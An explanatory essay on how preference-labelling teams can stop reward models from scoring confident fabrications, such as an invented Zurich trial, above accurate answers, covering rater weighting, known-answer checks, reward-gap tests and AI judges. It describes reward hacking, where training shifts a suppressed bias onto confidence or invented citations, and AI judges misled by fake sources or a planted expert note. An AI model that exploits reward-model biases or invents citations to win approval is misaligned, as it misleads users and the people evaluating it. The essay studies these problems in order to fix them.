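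Repeatedly estimating the raters' accuracy from their votes won't necessarily correct for a weakness that most of them share. Suppose that, among pairs with a fabrication, the better answer is equally often A and B, and that four raters are right 30% of the time and a fifth is right 80% of the time. If every true label were reversed, the same votes would make the four right 70% of the time and the fifth right 20% of the time. No method can tell these two explanations apart from the votes alone, and one that starts from the majority vote will favour the second, in which the fifth rater is usually wrong.

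### Separate weights for each type of pair

One fix is to give each rater a separate weight for each type of pair. With the weights in the table's last row, the same five votes would give the right answer on 86% of pairs with a fabrication, compared with 30% under a majority vote.

To use those weights, the team would need to know which pairs contain a fabrication, though not which answer it is in. It would be more realistic to sort pairs by something visible, such as whether exactly one answer cites a study. Suppose half of the pairs with one such citation contain a fabrication and half cite genuine research. Amy would be right on 60% of these pairs and Bob on 82.5%, so their weights would be 0.41 and 1.55. The five raters' weighted vote would then be right on 61% of the pairs with a fabrication. It would also be right on 95% of the pairs with genuine citations, down from 99% with a majority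 vote.

The team could also relabel the votes before running Dawid-Skene, recording whether the rater chose the more confident or the plainer answer instead of A or B. The confusion matrix would then have one row for pairs where the confident answer is better and another for pairs where the plain answer is better, so it could capture an attraction to confidence. The per-rater regression used in an audit measures the same tendency and also controls for length and position.

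Either version needs enough pairs of each type to estimate every rater's record, and the types must match the raters' actual weaknesses. In both versions, the votes alone are not enough to determine whether Bob or the other four are usually right.

### Starting from known answers

Known-answer pairs can settle that question. *VGGSounder* (2025), which labelled sounds and objects in videos, shows how to add them to Dawid-Skene. It fixed the true labels of its trusted items throughout the calculation and based each annotator's starting matrix on their mistakes on those items. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 trusted human labels to set the starting estimates for two language models that classified code comments.

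The starting point can matter more than the number of known answers. Suppose Bob has judged 50 pairs with a fabrication, and the team knows the answers to ten of them. He got eight of those ten right. If the method starts from the majority vote on the other 40, he agrees with it on about 18, and his first estimated accuracy is 53%. If it starts from the ten known answers alone, his estimate is 80%. With similar evidence that Amy and the others are right only 30% of the time, the first round would label 86% of the unknown pairs correctly. Later rounds can then refine these estimates rather than reinforce the majority's errors.

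As in screening, the known-answer pairs must resemble the rest of the data and have correct labels. Ten of them give only a rough estimate of one person's accuracy (the standard error for Bob is about 13 points). If the team has sorted pairs by a visible feature and a group includes both real and invented citations, raters like Amy will make mistakes on the same pairs, which violates the method's assumption that raters' errors are independent.

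Purificato and colleagues object that expert and trusted labels are expensive and have the same human uncertainty as any others. This objection is strong for matters of taste but weaker for an invented trial, because a checker with access to the literature can find evidence that a rater with three minutes can't.

### Asking raters to predict the vote

Another repair works without knowing any correct answers in advance. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others would answer. They then chose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that was more popular than people had predicted.

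The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. The average predicted vote for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular, meaning that it gets more votes than people predicted. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, because people on both sides were about equally sure.

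The same reasoning applies to the Zurich trial if the team asks raters which answer is accurate rather than which is better. Suppose 60% of raters choose the answer with the trial when the trial is invented, but 90% would choose it if the trial were real. Raters know these rates and start out thinking the trial is equally likely to be real or invented. A rater who finds the trial convincing raises the chance that it is real to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, and predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%, of raters will choose the answer with the trial. A rater who doubts the trial predicts 66% by the same calculation. The average prediction is 73%, but only 60% choose that answer. The accurate answer therefore gets 40% of the vote against a predicted 27%, which makes it surprisingly popular.

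The method is weaker with only a few votes per pair. With five raters, it would reject the invented trial 66% of the time, compared with 32% for a majority vote, but it would accept a real trial 92% of the time, compared with 99% for a majority vote. A team would have to decide whether catching more invented trials was worth rejecting more real ones.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors. The reduction was 14% on the general knowledge questions, the only ones answered by workers from Mechanical Turk, who are the participants most like preference raters. Those workers predicted close votes on most questions, which gave the method few chances to overturn the majority. The extra questions needn't take long, since these workers spent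 an average of 17 seconds on their answer, confidence and prediction combined.

The proof that the method works assumes a very large group of people who reason perfectly from the same background knowledge and have independent evidence. Prelec and colleagues show that the method can still work when some of these assumptions don't fully hold. For example, if people who find the prediction too hard guess an even split, the result moves closer to the majority vote.

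A more serious limit is that some raters must have evidence against the fabrication. If the invented trial would get 60% of the votes whether or not it were real, the predictions would not help expose it. Raters who fall for it must also expect more agreement than they get, which is plausible for a famous misconception but less certain for a trial nobody has heard of.

The results don't automatically carry over to panels of AI judges. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about language models, the surprisingly popular rule does worse on average than a majority vote, and proposes an inverted version that does better.

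### Why correcting each rater's scale doesn't help

Putting all raters on the same scale, as Raj does, can't change which answer a rater ranks higher. With a slope α and an offset β fitted to the rater, the difference between two corrected scores is

(α × r_A + β) − (α × r_B + β) = α × (r_A − r_B)

The offset cancels out, and a positive α doesn't change the sign. The same is true for a list of any length, so keeping the best of ten answers also gives the same result. Raj's reward model picked the answer people preferred in 68.34% of pairs with and without the correction.

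The correction can change the size of a lead. If α is 0.5, the fabrication's lead of 0.41 shrinks to about 0.21, and its predicted share of the vote falls from 60% to 55%. The fabrication still wins, but its smaller lead would have a weaker effect on training that uses the size of rewards. Raj found that the correction improved predictions of how likely people were to prefer each answer, mostly because of a minority of raters with unusual scales.

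Averaging several people's scores is different, because rescaling them can change which answers win. Ana, the generous rater from earlier, scored the accurate answers 0.8 points higher than the fabricated ones, while Ben scored the fabricated ones 0.5 points higher. Their average favours the accurate answers. If the team rescaled their scores to make both gaps the same size, Ben's mistake would cancel out Ana's correct judgment.

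## Testing whether the reward for fabrication has fallen

Choosing raters, training them and weighting their votes all change the labels. Users benefit only if a reward model trained on the new labels stops scoring fabrications above accurate answers. A team can estimate in advance how much the labels need to change, but it has to train and test reward models to find out whether the labels have changed enough.

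### How the mix of raters becomes a reward

Suppose that susceptible raters choose a confident fabrication 70% of the time and resistant raters choose it 20% of the time. If susceptible raters cast a share s of the votes, the fabrication gets

0.7 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.5 × s

It wins a majority once s exceeds 60%. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the vote into a reward lead. The last column below uses the earlier toy case, in which the starting model gives the fabrication one time in five and the optimisation strength β is 5.

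| Votes from susceptible raters | Vote for the fabrication | Its lead in reward | Its share of answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | +0.41 | 66% |
| 70% | 55% | +0.20 | 41% |
| 60% | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | −0.41 | 3% |

The top row matches the 60% vote for the Zurich trial. If a team replaces one in eight of its susceptible raters with resistant ones, it moves down a row and halves that lead. But training would still raise the share of fabricated answers from 20% to 41%.

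The percentages are shares of votes rather than of raters. If half the raters are susceptible and each judges twice as many pairs as a resistant rater, they cast two-thirds of the votes, and the fabrication wins with 53% of them. Raters who don't check claims may well work faster.

A real reward model is fitted to all the pairs together, so the table gives only a target for the labels. The team still has to measure the reward.

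### Comparing reward models

The cleanest comparison changes only the labels. The team trains several reward models from the same starting model, using the same questions and answers and the same number of labels for each. One uses everybody's votes, another uses votes from raters who did well on known-answer pairs, and another uses a weighted vote. A fourth model, trained on votes from the raters who did worst, is also useful. If it scores fabrications no higher than the others do, choosing different raters is unlikely to solve the problem. Each reward model needs a few training runs because results can vary somewhat even with identical labels.

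The team then scores known-answer pairs that none of the reward models has seen. Each pair comes in several versions, with the fabrication confident in some and hedged in others, and longer in some and shorter in others. For each version, the team reports

reward gap = reward of the fabricated answer − reward of the accurate answer

averaged over the pairs. A positive gap means that training would favour the fabrication.

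Raw reward gaps from different reward models aren't comparable, because each model has its own scale. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran five reward models on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that pairs good answers with worse ones. The good answers scored 2.8 higher on average with one model and 20.2 higher with another. Dividing each model's reward gap by its average lead on the benchmark puts the models on a common scale. The team should also report how often the fabrication scores higher, since only the ranking matters when a developer keeps the best of ten answers.

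The team should report ordinary accuracy alongside the gap, because a reward model that has learned nothing will have a gap near zero. They should measure accuracy on comparisons made by people outside all the groups. Otherwise each reward model will look most accurate on its own raters' comparisons.

About 400 pairs should be enough to detect a ten-point difference in how often two reward models score the fabrication higher. If the models rank a fifth of the pairs differently, the standard error of the difference is about two points.

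Apparently no one has published an experiment that trained reward models on preferences from differently selected raters and then measured fabrication. MultiPref lists expert and crowdworker votes separately, which would allow a first attempt.

*REALM* (2026) comes closest to such a test, although it trained text classifiers. Its method estimates each annotator's reliability while learning the task. On three datasets whose annotators varied widely in quality, it beat every alternative in all twelve comparisons, by up to 7.7 percentage points. On a dataset of toxic comments, training on majority votes gave 66.6% accuracy, compared with 70.8% when the noisy labels were used directly. The method's gains were larger where annotators' quality varied more, which supports measuring that variation before trying to correct for it. But these gains may not carry over, because careless labels on toxic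 comments are an easier problem than a shared attraction to confident answers.

### A smaller gap for the wrong reason

As with raters, testing only on pairs like the vitamin C one can mislead a team. These four reward models are invented:

| Reward model | Gap when the fabrication is confident | Gap when the fabrication hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original labels | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| Better at recognising the truth | −0.6 | −2.6 |
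| Indifferent to tone | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Attracted to hedges | −1.6 | +0.4 |

The last one looks best in the first column, but it would reward a model for writing that a trial in Zurich "may have found" fewer colds, and would rank that claim above a plain, correct statement. This flaw shows only in the second column.

The errors in the test pairs can also be too easy to spot. *RewardBench 2* took some of the wrong answers to its factual questions from models' ordinary output and got others by instructing a model to make subtle mistakes. Reward models had the most trouble when all the wrong answers came from ordinary output. So a team that asks a language model to write its fabrications may wrongly conclude that the problem has gone. It would do better to collect fabrications that models produced without being told to, although these take longer to find and check.

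Even expert checking is unreliable. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level experts judged claims from AI-written research reports in fields where they had published. They were right on only 60.8% of a small set of claims with established answers, even though they knew that hidden tests would affect their pay. If a random fraction e of the test pairs have reversed labels, the measured gap shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its true size. With a fifth of the labels reversed, a true gap of 0.41 would appear as 0.25. One check by one expert is therefore not enough for the pairs used to choose the team's reward model.

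The hardest problem is that training changes which answers the reward model has to score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model using a public reward model and a penalty for each word fragment it wrote. The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, though its score on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

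Their explanation is that features such as length and confidence are correlated with one another and with quality, so when a developer stops one from earning reward, training exploits another. They prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to tell the two apart.

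A team can use the reward gap on known-answer pairs to reject bad reward models with little work, but then has to optimise against the remaining ones and fact-check the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models, either by further training or by keeping the highest-scoring of several answers, and recording changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. A test for fabrication should also record the number of invented sources per answer.

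### What reward models already favour

Existing reward models favour confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, an early demonstration of this, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers from the first RewardBench. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently gave more reward to the one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 than to the one with 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad.

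They tried two corrections. One fine-tuned the reward model to favour high confidence on answers that raters had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. The other left the reward model alone and adjusted its output during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward without the confidence score, the average is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 0, an answer with r = 1 gets a final reward of 1.8 when the model states 90% confidence and 0.4 when it states 20%. For an answer with r = −1, the final rewards are −1.8 and −0.4. Stating high confidence therefore raises the final reward only for answers that already score well.

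Both corrections made models' stated confidence a better guide to their accuracy. With the fine-tuned reward model, a Llama-3 model's calibration error on school maths problems was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. But neither correction uses information about whether an answer is true. If most raters chose the answer with the Zurich trial, fine-tuning would train the reward model to reward high confidence in that answer. The other correction would also reward high confidence in the fabrication if its reward were above average.

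Fein and colleagues tested newer reward models with ordinary language instead of numerical scores, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. They compared the rewards with an ideal order in which a plain correct answer scores highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one.

None of the five reward models followed that order. Adding a hedge to the correct answer reduced how often it beat an unhedged wrong answer by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 to 30.6 points across the models. The most accurate of the five on the wider benchmark was among the most biased. When it scored the same wrong answer with and without a hedge, it gave the hedged version a higher score in at most 10% of cases on any of the four question sets.

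To correct this, the researchers collected the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which it computes a reward, for hedged and plain versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed the part of each new activation h that lies along it:

corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

Setting α to 1 removed the whole component and almost eliminated the penalty for a hedged correct answer, which then ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points. Average accuracy on the wider benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

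The corrected reward models also came to favor hedges somewhat, as described above. When a reward model already ranks the bare answers to a question correctly, it should always score the plain correct answer higher than the same answer with a hedge. The four newer models did so in 85% to 100% of cases before the correction, depending on the question set, but in only 56% to 77% after it. They were more likely to score the hedged version higher when they had ranked the bare answers wrongly, so they did not favor hedges indiscriminately. The published comparisons don't include a hedged wrong answer against a plain correct one, which would show how much harm this does.

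The strength of the correction matters too. In a related test with confidence labels of low, medium and high, the full-strength correction raised the correlation between a reward model's preferred label and the correctness of the answer from 0.18 to 0.39. At one and a half times that strength, the correlation was only 0.01. For another reward model, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at full strength but stayed at 0.35 at half strength. A team therefore has to tune the strength, α, for each reward model, using different pairs from those in the final test.

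These experiments used short quiz answers and a stock phrase, not invented trials. They also don't show where the bias came from, which could be human raters, AI-generated labels or the underlying language model.

### Correcting the model or the raters

Correcting the reward model is far cheaper than hiring or retraining people. Fein and colleagues needed between 500 and about 1,200 examples for each question set, and no new raters. But their method can only remove a feature that the reward model already responds to. It can't add the information that nobody ran the Zurich trial. If the original reward model can't detect the fabrication at all, removing its bias towards confidence leaves a reward gap of zero, so training no longer encourages the fabrication but doesn't discourage it either.

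Invented detail is also harder to correct than a missing hedge, because good answers also contain named studies and exact figures. Removing the reward for citing a study would penalise answers that cite real ones. The same method had a similar problem with sycophancy, where the researchers couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

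Better labels can supply the missing facts, but slightly better raters may not produce good enough labels. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that many reward models already outperform non-expert raters, and that only the highest-quality labels can improve them further. If so, the small gain from hiring people who do well on a reflection test may not improve a strong reward model. The money would be better spent on fact-checked labels for a few thousand pairs that contain citations and figures. The team could correct for tone separately inside the reward model, which takes little work, and test the two changes together, since each may alter the effect of the other.

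### AI judges as raters

A team could replace its raters with a language model, which can label consistently, but matching the majority of people doesn't help with a fabrication that fools most of them. When Liang and colleagues gave a model explicit definitions of several kinds of bullshit, its labels matched the majority of human labels 70% to 90% of the time. It matched them every time when at least 80% of the people agreed.

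On MultiPref, AI judges sided more with crowdworkers than with experts. Jha tested three open models and counted only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

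In Jha's preplanned main analysis, which used all the pairs, the differences were only 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three were not clearly different from zero. Swapping the order of the answers had a much larger effect, reversing the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned the preferences of crowdworkers whose labels their developers used in training, but could not check this. The result also doesn't show that the judges share the crowdworkers' tendency to favor fabrications, since experts and crowdworkers also differ in taste.

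Current judges resist a confident tone well but are much worse with invented sources. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, took 500 questions about common misconceptions and had a language model rewrite the answers. In one version, the wrong answer sounded certain and the correct one hesitant. In another, the wrong answer cited invented research, such as a study by "Dr. Smith at MIT", and the correct one cited nothing. The judges chose the correct answer this often:

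| Judge | Against a confident tone | Against invented citations | Against invented citations, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

The questions come from a well-known benchmark, so the judges probably already knew many of the answers. They still preferred a false claim with an invented source in 21% to 49% of cases. An unfamiliar fabrication such as the Zurich trial would probably be harder to detect.

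The warning told the judges to watch for citations that lend false authority. It helped more than asking a judge to review its own verdict, which raised Claude's score only to 84.4%. When reviewing its verdict, the judge typically recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still found no bias because the answer was relevant to the question. The gain from the warning is hard to interpret because only the wrong answers had citations, so a judge that distrusted every citation would have scored 100%. Yin and colleagues would need to include correct answers with genuine sources to show that the warning improved discrimination.

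Judges available in 2024 were more sensitive to tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that phrases expressing certainty or doubt affected all five models it tested, though they affected the more capable ones less. Like the human raters studied by Zhou and colleagues, the judges tended to prefer plain statements to emphatic ones. Judges seem to have improved since then, but only at ignoring tone, which is the easier half of the problem.

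Tools should help a judge check sources, but the judge also has to act on what it finds. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also seen a false note from a supposed expert saying that the work had failed, and it failed the agent despite its own check. Plausible arguments can also mislead judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that, with the image, question and answer unchanged, an ordinary explanation of the answer shifted judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

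### Giving language models the receptivity scale

In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and several smaller models to rate how profound Pennycook and colleagues' statements were, from 1 to 5. The models gave the meaningless statements an average of 3.70, while people gave them 2.56.

As with human raters, a model can score nonsense highly because it rates everything highly or because it fails to distinguish nonsense from meaningful statements. GPT-4 rated mundane, motivational and meaningless statements all higher than people did, by similar amounts, so it was no worse at telling them apart. Some smaller models overrated only the meaningless ones. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made no difference, but showing it one or three example ratings brought its scores for nonsense down to human levels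 and left its scores for the other two kinds unchanged. Llama 2 gave higher ratings with RLHF than without it, which hints that preference training makes models more likely to overrate nonsense. But its ratings were higher for every kind of statement, and one pair of models is weak evidence.

Those models are now old. The closest newer test is by the German researcher Christoph Heilig. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), he found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave higher ratings to "pseudo-literary" nonsense, even with their reasoning features switched on. Unlike the existence of a trial, literary merit is a matter of taste, so the finding is better evidence about style than about facts.

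Models have improved at a related task, refusing to go along with a nonsensical question. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every vendor accepted such questions at least half the time. Anthropic's later models objected to more than 70% of them. These figures come from BullshitBench, a benchmark of 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Arena reports that Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better on it than other companies' models. But a careful reader can find the flaw in a nonsensical question without looking anything up. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that did well on the benchmark, still preferred the answer with the invented citation about one time in five.

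A team should test an AI judge on the same known-answer pairs it gives human applicants, some with genuine citations and others with invented ones. Testing the judge matters more, because one susceptible person produces a few hundred bad labels, while a susceptible judge may label the whole dataset.
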